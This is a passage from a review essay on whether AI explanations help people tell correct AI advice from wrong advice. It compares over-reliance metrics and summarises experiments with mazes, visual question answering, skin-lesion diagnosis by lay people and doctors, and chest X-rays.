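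## What appropriate trust is and how it is measured

To test whether an explanation helps people decide which answers to accept, researchers have to measure both what people believe about the model and what they do with its answers.

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and reliance is acting on the system's output. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that neither guarantees the other. A doctor short of time may accept answers from a system she distrusts, and a very self-confident doctor may override a system he trusts. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one.

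Trust is appropriate when a system's perceived trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from earlier work and treats trust as a decision to hand a task to the model. People over-trust the model when they overestimate it and hand over too much, and under-trust it when they underestimate it and hand over too little. Some people believe the model is better than they are but do the task themselves anyway, as some drivers prefer a manual gearbox. This counts as inconsistency, not under-trust. The definition assumes that either the user or the model does the whole task.

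A user whose trust matches the model's overall accuracy may still accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Suppose a model names birds correctly 70% of the time, and a user who knows this accepts a random 70% of its answers. The user then accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, whereas accepting every answer would be right in 70%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, therefore defines appropriate reliance case by case, as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

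### Counting over-reliance

Suppose a model answers 100 questions of the form "duck or goose?" and gets 70 right. The user accepts or rejects each answer.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Model wrong | 18 | 12 | 30 |

The user judged correctly in 56 + 12 = 68 of the 100 cases, so user accuracy is 68%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2022) measures over-reliance as a fraction of the cases where the AI is wrong, which gives 18/30 = 60% here. He et al. describe it as a fraction of all interactions, which gives 18/100 = 18%. Under-reliance is 14/70 = 20% by the first method and 14/100 = 14% by the second.

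Over-reliance measured as a share of all decisions depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model had been right 90 times out of 100 and the user still accepted 60% of its wrong answers, over-reliance would fall from 18% to 6%, although the user would be no better at catching errors.

He et al. also let participants answer "unsure" and exclude those responses. If our user had been unsure about 10 of the 18 wrong answers they accepted, accuracy would rise to 68/90 = 76% and over-reliance would fall to 8/90 = 9%. Being unsure may be sensible, but both figures would improve without the user judging any more answers correctly.

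Many experiments ask for the user's own answer before showing the model's. Suppose the user was right at first on 18 of the 30 questions that the model got wrong, and then switched to the model's answer on 6 of them. On the other 12 questions, the user had already chosen the same wrong answer as the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from such agreement. On the 70 questions that the model got right, suppose the user was wrong at first 20 times and switched 6 times. Two measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses, count only the disagreements:

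$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switches from wrong to right}}{\text{user first wrong, model right}}=\frac{6}{20}=30\%$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{user first right, model wrong}}=\frac{12}{18}=67\%$$

The table gives four over-reliance figures for the same 100 decisions. Raees and Papangelis describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but they calculate it with the formula in the last row.

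| Counted as over-reliance | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | All decisions | 18/100 = 18% |
| Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers | 18/30 = 60% |
| Switches from right to wrong | User first right, model wrong | 6/18 = 33% |
| Switches from right to wrong | All first disagreements | 6/38 = 16% |

Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may stick to their first answer, and that many real decisions do not include this step. Blind users asking about a photograph, for example, usually have no independent answer to give.

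Researchers also use different criteria for when reliance is excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three, and they disagree about our user:

- People accept answers more often than the system is right. This is true of the user, who accepted 74% of the answers when only 70% were right.
- People accept wrong answers more often than right ones. This is false, since the rates are 60% and 80%.
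- People switch from right to wrong more readily than from wrong to right. This is true, though only just, at 33% and 30%.

### More acceptance or better discrimination

An explanation makes reliance more appropriate only if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It may instead make them accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Suppose we repeat the 100 decisions with two explanations, one merely persuasive and the other revealing.

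| | No explanation | Persuasive | Revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 56 | 65 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 18 | 24 | 15 |
| User accuracy | 68% | 71% | 71% |

Both explanations raise accuracy by three points. The persuasive one adds nine right acceptances and six wrong ones, and the revealing one prevents three wrong acceptances. If *p* is the model's accuracy, *h* the share of right answers that the user accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, then

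$$\text{user accuracy}=p\,h+(1-p)(1-f)$$

When the model is usually right, accepting more of its answers tends to raise decision accuracy. Our user could reach 70% by accepting every answer without reading it. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore warn that accuracy alone is not enough to judge an explanation. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) nevertheless defines appropriate reliance in a way that makes it equal to decision accuracy, and by that definition both explanations would be equally good. The difference between them matters when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad as rejecting a right one, the weighted number of mistakes is 5 + 2 × 24 = 53 with the persuasive explanation and 14 + 2 × 15 = 44 with the revealing one.

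The overall rate at which people accept an AI's recommendations is no better a measure of appropriate trust. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. Their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they follow.

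Reporting *h* and *f* separately solves most of the problem. The gap between them is 20 percentage points without an explanation, 13 with the persuasive one and 30 with the revealing one. But this gap has to shrink as acceptance approaches 100%, even if people's ability to spot errors stays the same. Signal detection theory, a way of describing how people tell signal from noise, corrects for this with

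$$d'=z(h)-z(f)$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The values are 0.59, 0.62 and 0.84, so the persuasive explanation hardly changed the user's ability to discriminate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also separates the two effects. It divides the gap between the best attainable score and people's actual score into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and a loss from misjudging when it is right.

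### The case for explanations in four premises

The usual case for showing users explanations can be written as an argument with four premises:

1. The explanation reflects the model's reasons.
2. It looks different when the answer is wrong.
3. The user can see the difference.
4. The user acts on it.

If all four hold, explanations should improve discrimination, but losses at each step compound. If 80% of wrong answers came with a different-looking explanation, users noticed 80% of those differences, and they acted on 80% of what they noticed, explanations would help them catch only about half of the wrong answers.

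Interventions provide the best evidence that explanations can reflect a model's reasons. Some heatmaps predict fairly well what happens when researchers block parts of the image, and some reasoning models often mention planted cues, although omissions are still common. Explanations may help users judge when to trust a model even if they don't reflect its reasons. In the system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, users learned to spot wrong answers from highlighting that had nothing to do with the system's reasons. However, such a signal could stop working when the model or the questions change, and users could not anticipate this.

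Whether readers can tell explanations of wrong answers from explanations of right ones depends on what they can compare them with. He et al. scored explanations from three models on three sets of questions, using scales from 0 to 1. Explanations of right answers scored 0.106 higher on average than those of wrong answers for the accuracy of their visual details, and 0.100 higher for how well they supported the answer. But they scored only 0.011 higher for agreement with common sense and 0.004 higher for informativeness. Someone who judges an explanation by whether it sounds sensible and informative therefore has almost no way to tell whether the answer is right. A right answer can also come with a bad explanation, such as one that mentions the green head of the female mallard, and a user who relies on that explanation will reject the answer.

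Vasconcelos and colleagues show most clearly that users can tell correct AI suggestions from wrong ones, although they used mazes instead of photographs. Participants had to choose the true exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. On the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing the wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.

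A user can reject a maze solution that crosses a wall, but a heatmap on a photograph offers no such check. A bright patch over a dog doesn't show whether "husky" is the right breed. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations and that highlights on images give incomplete information about a model.

Whether users act on an explanation depends on whether they bother to check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of simply accepting the answer. In a simple version of this account, checking always reveals the truth, *B* is the reward for a right decision and *q* is the chance that the AI is right. Checking is then the best choice if

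$$c_{\text{check}}<(1-q)\,B\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_{\text{check}}<c_{\text{task}}$$

where *c* is the cost in effort. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort when the reward is 50 cents, but only 0.2 cents when the reward is 1 cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid these two bonuses in an experiment with 114 people and found less over-reliance with the larger one.

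Their other results mostly fit the account. Written directions such as "left, up, right" take more effort to follow than a highlighted path, and they led to more over-reliance. Across all mazes, people with written directions did no better than people with no explanation. The highlighted path made no difference on small mazes, which people could easily solve alone. Participants were willing to give up more pay for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow. But the account also predicted a benefit on medium-sized mazes, and none appeared. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. The experiments show that people catch more errors when checking is easy, but they don't prove that explanations can help only when checking takes less effort than the task.

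A sighted user may be able to recognize a dog in a photograph as quickly as they could check the explanation. An explanation that names the relevant row in a crowded table could save them much more effort. Blind users often cannot do the task or check the explanation without help, so on this account, they have little reason to do anything but accept or ignore the answer.

A competing view is that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust or makes people fixate on the suggested answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. They also report that measures that force people to think first, such as making them wait for the explanation, reduced acceptance of right answers as well as wrong ones.

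### Ratings, predictions and decisions

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people to rate it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants rated how they related to an AI, including how much they trusted it. Higher ratings correlated with higher accuracy (0.26) but also with more over-reliance (0.22), as would happen if people simply accepted more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Ratings can also mislead, since Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. Asking people whether they would rely on a system in future, as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* does, records an intention, which they may not act on.

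Another approach is to ask people to predict the model's behaviour, for example its answer to a new question. This tests whether they understand the model, but someone can predict that it will call every white bird a swan without knowing which of the birds are swans. He et al. instead had participants predict whether each answer was correct, without seeing the image. This measures discrimination directly, but participants did not have to use the answer. In practice, a person who thinks an answer is probably wrong might still act on it because there is no time to find a better one.

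Decisions show what people do, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) argues that evaluations should measure objective performance and recovery from errors as well as ratings. But decisions do not show why people made them. In the duck-and-goose example, 12 of the 18 wrong answers that users accepted matched what they already thought. Most experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used crowd workers, who may take less care than people with something at stake. Open-ended descriptions, unlike an answer of "duck" or "goose", may be partly right, so users cannot simply accept or reject them.

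Records of everyday use avoid the artificial setting but lack other information. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to label 489,283 replies to text chatbots. When the chatbot had made a checkable claim, users disputed it or asked for support for it 28.7% of the time. The paper counted the other replies as acceptance, although those users may have checked the claim elsewhere or silently disbelieved it. The records also don't show which claims were true, so nobody can calculate over-reliance from them.

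### Trust in vision-language models

Few researchers have applied any of these measures to vision-language models. Chiatti and colleagues searched mainly for work from a single year and kept 43 of 157 candidate papers for their review. Most research on methods dealt with hallucinations or deliberate attacks, and researchers often used other AI models in place of users. The main exceptions were a study of people creating images with a model and one that tested whether people would let a model estimate calories from photographs of food.

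To begin filling this gap, Chiatti and colleagues held a workshop in December 2024 with eight students and staff from a university in Berlin. Participants worked in pairs. One person watched short videos and read descriptions of them to a blindfolded partner, who answered questions. GPT-4o received the same descriptions, while Video-LLaMA, a small vision-language model, received the videos. GPT-4o and the blindfolded players both got 75% right. Video-LLaMA got about 30% right and often described objects that weren't there.

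The participants said they distrusted Video-LLaMA and suggested dropping it from the game. This distrust was appropriate given the model's low accuracy. But they also found GPT-4o's answers more believable even when those answers were wrong, which risks over-reliance. The workshop involved eight technically trained people and models that are now well out of date, so its findings can only suggest questions for larger studies. The workshop also did not compare answers with and without explanations.

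Chiatti and colleagues also showed the participants a design for a research tool with a trust slider from 0 to 100. The participants wanted to try the model before setting the slider. Because trust can drop sharply after early failures, Chiatti and colleagues recommend measuring it throughout a study. To tell whether a drop is appropriate, researchers would also have to record which of the model's answers were right and which ones each participant accepted.

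## Experiments with users who are not experts

Explanations could help non-experts learn what a model is good and bad at, so that they know when to expect mistakes, or help them judge a particular answer. Researchers have tested both uses, and the results have been mostly disappointing from the start.

### Early experiments

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether explanations help people predict what a visual question answering model will do. Each of the 280 crowd workers saw 100 images with the same question, such as "Is it raining?" Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 images, some workers received feedback after each prediction. The other 50 images were the test.

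The explanations were an attention map, a Grad-CAM heatmap, or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without showing the answers themselves. None of them made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. Feedback alone raised accuracy from 62.7% to 75.8% for predicting failures and from 21.3% to 51.1% for predicting exact answers. Workers learned, for example, that the model often answered "no" to the question about rain whatever the image showed.

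The bar charts may have contained little information that could help the workers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained small networks to predict the model's failures, using far more examples than the workers saw. A network given the five confidence values was right 61% of the time, hardly better than the 58% from always predicting that the model would be correct. A network given the confidence in all 1,000 possible answers was right 81% of the time. A network given the question and the heatmap was right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for one given the question and ordinary image features, so the heatmaps did contain some information about failures that the workers did not manage to use. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

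These workers predicted what a model would do but did not have to act on its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied decisions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found a flaw in earlier experiments that had reported benefits from explanations. The AI in those experiments was usually far more accurate than the participants. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, an explanation can look useful even if it only persuades people to agree with the AI.

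Bansal and colleagues selected questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave written reasons for an answer to the logic question. On every task, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's confidence. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In a pilot study with beer reviews, people relied less on wrong advice if the explanation also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer.

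### Models that could not see colour

Sieker and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice what a model cannot do. Their experiment included the model that mentioned green trees after receiving a greyscale photograph. The researchers gave three small question-answering models either colour or greyscale images. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly with the colour image and wrongly with the greyscale one, so the missing colour caused every wrong answer.

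The 160 participants always saw the images in colour and did not know about the manipulation. Half saw only the questions and answers, and the other half also saw the models' written explanations. Each person rated 32 answers on five-point scales for how well the AI recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. Every rating of the greyscale models was higher with explanations, including the colour rating, which should have been lower, or at least no higher, if the explanations had exposed the fault. The table shows averages over the models and the two image collections in the study.

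| Rating from 1 to 5 | Greyscale, answer only | Greyscale, with explanation | Colour, answer only | Colour, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Recognises materials | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Understands the scene | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Competent overall | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations create an illusion of competence, but the illusion was weak. Depending on the model and the image collection, participants rated the failing models' overall competence between 1.6 and 1.9 without explanations and between 1.9 and 2.2 with them, still far below the middle of the scale. Both groups also recognised wrong answers about equally well, calling 88% of them incorrect without explanations and 90% with explanations.

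Participants noticed that the explanations did not fit the images. One question asked whether a scene contained more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. The greyscale model wrongly answered yes, "because there is a large yellow shiny cylinder". On average, participants rated such explanations between 1.5 and 2.0 out of 5 for consistency with the image, but they still rated the models' abilities more highly than people who had seen no explanation did. Sieker and colleagues suggest that the models guessed colours from the question or the context, which hid their inability to detect colour. Participants may have taken a fluent but false sentence about yellow objects as a sign that the model could detect yellow.

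Part of the increase may be justified. A greyscale image still shows shapes, and someone who sees only a wrong answer can't tell which ability failed. An explanation that correctly mentions spheres and a cube is evidence that the model can distinguish shapes, so a higher rating for shapes may be more accurate. With explanations, the gap between the ratings for shapes and colours also widened slightly, from 0.4 to 0.6 points. However, the higher rating for colours has no such justification.

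Poor explanations could also lower people's opinion of a model that was right. PJ-X, one of the models, writes its explanation in a separate step after choosing the answer. With colour images, all of its answers in the study were correct, but its competence rating was 4.5 without explanations and 3.7 with them. Participants found its explanations less consistent with the images than those of the other models.

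Participants in this experiment had little chance to get to know a model, because each saw a mixture of answers from different models, some with colour and some without. The crowd workers in the 2018 experiment, by contrast, had 50 rounds of practice with one model and one question. Here, participants could also see the right answer for themselves in most cases, so the experiment can't show how explanations affect people who need the model's help.

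### Lay people judging moles

The task in Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, was much harder to check by eye. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanomas, which are dangerous skin cancers, from ordinary moles (nevi) in photographs. Participants first studied a short guide to the warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person then judged 12 images, half of them melanomas, with advice from an image classifier. The researchers selected the images so that the classifier was correct on 10 of the 12 (83.3%) for every participant.

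Participants received the advice in one of four forms, assigned at random. Some saw only the classifier's prediction and its confidence. Others saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short text written by GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI. About half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. The others saw the advice together with the image, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

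Advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, which was still below the classifier's own accuracy. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, as accuracy on ordinary moles rose by 11 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas changed by half a point, which was not significant.

The type of explanation affected accuracy both when the classifier was right and when it was wrong. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

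| Form of advice | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The four forms rank in the same order in every column. The forms that helped more when the classifier was right also did more harm when it was wrong, and the loss was always about 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain. We would expect this if the explanations differed mainly in how strongly they persuaded people to follow the classifier, not in how well they helped people recognise its errors.

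The sizes of these effects are uncertain. When Xu and colleagues tested the gain and the loss separately, text did not make a significant difference to either compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.183 for the gain and p = 0.108 for the loss). Only the gap between the two was significant (p = 0.035). One reason for the uncertainty is that each person saw only two wrong predictions, and the change in answers could be measured only for people who answered before seeing the advice. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly 78 people answered first and then received text, giving 156 answers to images that the classifier got wrong. The extra loss of 6.5 points is then about ten answers.

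*Nature Medicine* published a journal version in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), reports the same gain of about 13% and loss of about 21% for text explanations.

### Why the text persuaded people

Three dermatologists rated how accurate and how informative each explanation was. Text had its clearest advantage when the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, raising lay users' accuracy by about 9 points more than similar images did and 11 points more than heatmaps. For good explanations of correct predictions, the differences were not significant. Poor text persuaded people when poor heatmaps did not, which helped them only because the classifier was right.

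When the classifier was wrong, text that the dermatologists had rated highly lowered accuracy by 12 points more than highly rated heatmaps did. Xu and colleagues made many such comparisons, and the dermatologists agreed only moderately with each other, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT news article about the journal version, reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Text explanations also made them more confident in their wrong answers.

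An explanation can receive good ratings for accuracy and still support a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the statement "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, so this may well have been true. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely described signs that were absent from the image, but often cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present. Lay people who checked such an explanation against the photograph would probably have found what it described, but would have needed medical knowledge to see that it was not enough for a diagnosis.

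Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why text might persuade people more than the other explanations. People have to interpret a heatmap and carefully compare similar images, while a text connects the visible features to a conclusion and takes little effort to read. The words "irregular border" may also change how people see a border that they would otherwise have thought normal. The experiment did not test either idea.

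The classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers then gave GPT-4V the image and the classifier's label and asked it to explain the label. Unlike the heatmap, GPT-4V's text was therefore not derived from the classifier's computation, and GPT-4V also gave reasons for wrong labels.

The prompt also told GPT-4V to be as brief as possible and to "Only list criteria that you are certain" about. It gave GPT-4V no option to disagree with the label or mention signs of the other diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have made the text sound more confident. Their results therefore apply to confident, one-sided explanations by a second model. People might respond differently to a model that explains its own diagnosis and mentions evidence against it. The lay experiment also took place in spring 2024, and current models are much more capable than GPT-4V.

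### When text explanations raise average accuracy

Text explanations increased both the gains and the losses, so their average effect depends on how often the classifier is right. The figures from the experiment allow a rough calculation. Let *p* be the classifier's accuracy, and assume that the gains and losses stay the same whatever *p* is. The average changes in lay accuracy, in percentage points, are then

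$$\text{with text}=13.4\,p-21.1\,(1-p),\qquad \text{prediction only}=8.6\,p-14.6\,(1-p)$$

Text is better if its extra gain outweighs its extra loss:

$$4.8\,p>6.5\,(1-p)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{6.5}{11.3}\approx 58\%$$

At the accuracy used in the experiment, 83.3%, the formulas give improvements of 7.7 points with text and 4.7 points with only the prediction, close to the observed 7.7 and 4.8.

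When the classifier is 58% accurate, however, people would do better without any advice, because its prediction lowers their accuracy by about 1.3 points with or without text. The prediction alone starts to help when the classifier is 63% accurate, and the prediction with text at 61%. Under these assumptions, whenever a classifier is accurate enough to help lay people, adding text raises their average accuracy further, although it also makes them follow more of the classifier's mistakes.

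The assumption of constant effects is unlikely to hold exactly. People who see a classifier make frequent mistakes may stop following it, which would reduce both the gains and the losses. The threshold also changes with the estimates used. Adjusting for participants' age, gender and other characteristics gives an extra gain of 5.1 points and an extra loss of 6.2 points, which moves the threshold to 55%. Since neither difference was significant on its own, the true threshold could be much higher or lower.

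Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If losing a right answer through wrong advice is twice as bad as gaining one through right advice is good, the threshold rises to 13.0/17.8, or 73%. A classifier with high overall accuracy may also do much worse on some kinds of image. If it is right about only half of all unusual moles, the prediction alone would lower lay users' accuracy on those moles by 3.0 points, and the prediction with text would lower it by 3.9 points, even if text raised accuracy across all moles.

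### Doctors and medical students

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had practised for six years on average. Their task was harder than the lay participants' because they had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed one of four skin conditions that are difficult to recognise. They had no patient history and could not examine the patient. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

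Without advice, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. With advice, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. Text helped least, raising the accuracy of the first diagnosis by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though this difference was not significant. Zewe reports that doctors performed best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, this was true of the first diagnosis, but heatmaps led to the largest improvement when all three diagnoses counted (48.8 points, compared with 45.0 for the prediction alone).

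Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resist wrong advice because they check explanations against their own knowledge, while lay people use explanations to form an opinion. But the doctors' accuracy started at about 11.5%, so it could not fall far. It also would not fall when a doctor relied on bad advice by replacing a wrong diagnosis with the AI's equally wrong one.

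The doctors also made limited use of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, while the AI was right in about 80%. So they put the AI's diagnosis first in at most about two fifths of the cases where it was right. They probably often listed it second or third, since accuracy across all three diagnoses improved twice as much as accuracy of the first. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may have been a general reluctance to put the AI's diagnosis first.

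A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise matters. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among doctors than among students. It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

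This measure also counts people who ignored the AI but got the same cases wrong on their own. This affects another finding, that people who perform worst without help are the most likely to follow wrong advice. Deferential lay people had an initial accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others. But to avoid being labelled deferential, a person had to answer correctly on at least one of the two images that the classifier got wrong. One image in 12 is worth 8.3 percentage points, more than the 6.7-point gap between the groups, so some of the gap may come from the definition.

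Explanations also affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Doctors' confidence barely correlated with their accuracy without advice (0.08), but the correlation rose to 0.49 with text explanations. For lay people, text explanations made the match worse when the classifier was wrong.

### Seeing the advice first

People who see advice before they have formed an opinion may find it harder to judge independently. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the share of lay people who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the advice came first. The largest increase among doctors was 19 points, in the group that received text. According to Columbia DBMI, lead author Orson Xu sees this as a sign that even physicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

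In the preprint, neither increase was statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, each combination of explanation and order included only about 19 doctors, so an increase of 19 percentage points is about four doctors.

Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. Their results give some reason to expect this to reduce deference to the AI, but it did not make people more accurate overall. By the end of the experiment, accuracy differed between diagnosing first and seeing the advice first by only half a point for lay people and two points for doctors, and neither difference was significant.

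## Experiments with doctors who receive explained advice

The primary care doctors in the dermatology experiment got so few diagnoses right on their own that wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. Chest X-rays make a better test because many doctors learn to read them without becoming experts. These doctors know enough to question an AI's suggestion but may still need its help. Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students with this kind of training, most of whom were not radiologists.

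### The same advice with four kinds of explanation

Each participant judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. Each X-ray came with some information about the patient and one finding that the AI suggested, such as pneumonia. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. In one block the AI's suggestion had no explanation, and in the other three it came with a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The order of the blocks was random, and the best-performing fifth of participants received double pay.

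Participants believed that each block came from a different AI model, but a single image classifier made all the suggestions, so differences between blocks should come from the explanations and not from the advice. The researchers chose the X-rays so that 70% of the suggestions were correct according to three radiologists. The text decoder that generated the explanations was trained on radiologists' reports, so it reproduced how they express certainty and doubt.

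Accuracy over all cases did not differ significantly between the four blocks. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, however, participants who saw only the text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both text and heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the heatmap. Across all cases, participants who saw only the text agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other blocks.

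A rough calculation shows how text can increase over-reliance and leave average accuracy unchanged. Suppose it makes people accept 7 more of every 100 wrong suggestions and 3 more of every 100 right ones. With 70% of suggestions right, the change in accuracy in percentage points is

$$0.7\times 3-0.3\times 7=0$$

Overall agreement would rise by 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 points, close to the 3.5 points that Kayser and colleagues observed, so their results are roughly what we would expect if text mainly made people agree more.

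Participants liked the text best. When they ranked the four versions from 1 (best) to 4, text averaged 1.85, the combination 2.05, the suggestion alone 2.98 and the heatmap 3.11. They estimated that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. Studies often use ratings like these as evidence for explained medical AI. Myronenko (2025) reports that expert radiologists felt more confident and finished reports faster when they saw a chest X-ray model's full reasoning. The radiologists may have judged the X-rays better, or they may have agreed with the model more readily.

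### Revealing, confusing, misleading and convincing explanations

Kayser and colleagues used radiologists' ratings to split the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half, then divided each half by whether the advice was right.

| | Lower-rated explanation | Higher-rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong | Revealing | Misleading |
| Advice right | Confusing | Convincing |

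In a revealing case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung. The poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake and do better than those who saw only the suggestion. In a confusing case, the AI correctly suggested aspiration (material inhaled into the lungs), but the poor explanations made participants doubt it. In a misleading case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the explanation supported this with largely accurate details. In a convincing case, the suggestion of pneumonia and the explanation were both good, and participants' accuracy was high, especially with text explanations.

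An explanation therefore helps people tell right advice from wrong if its quality matches that of the advice. In revealing and convincing cases taken together, participants with both text and a heatmap were 6.3 points more accurate than those without an explanation, 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone and 4.5 points more accurate than those with a heatmap alone. In confusing and misleading cases, heatmaps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The combination lowered it by 3.9 points, which was just short of statistical significance. These losses help explain why the combination had no clear advantage across all cases.

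The quality of an explanation affected participants' decisions less when it was text than when it was a heatmap. In confusing cases, where the AI's suggestion was right but the text was poor, participants still accepted the suggestion and were 6.6 points more accurate than with heatmaps. But in misleading cases, participants who saw text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than those who saw no explanation.

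The 10.1-point figure is based on few images, because only about 24 of the 80 suggestions were wrong and only some of those came with a highly rated explanation. Across all wrong suggestions, Kayser and colleagues report that text did significantly worse than the heatmap and the combination, but they don't report that it did significantly worse than no explanation. Some of their effects lost significance after they corrected for the number of tests, though the benefit of the combination in revealing and convincing cases remained significant. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that text alone is worse than the other explanations than that it is worse than no explanation.

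A doctor at work also has no panel of radiologists to rate the explanation. She cannot tell a revealing explanation from a confusing one unless she already knows whether the advice is right. The four cases are more useful to developers, who can measure, before releasing a system, how often good explanations accompany wrong advice.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Another experiment found a large benefit from written reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to diagnose 20 patients each. The radiologists had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI scans. The quiz is multiple choice, but the radiologists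 had to write their own diagnosis.

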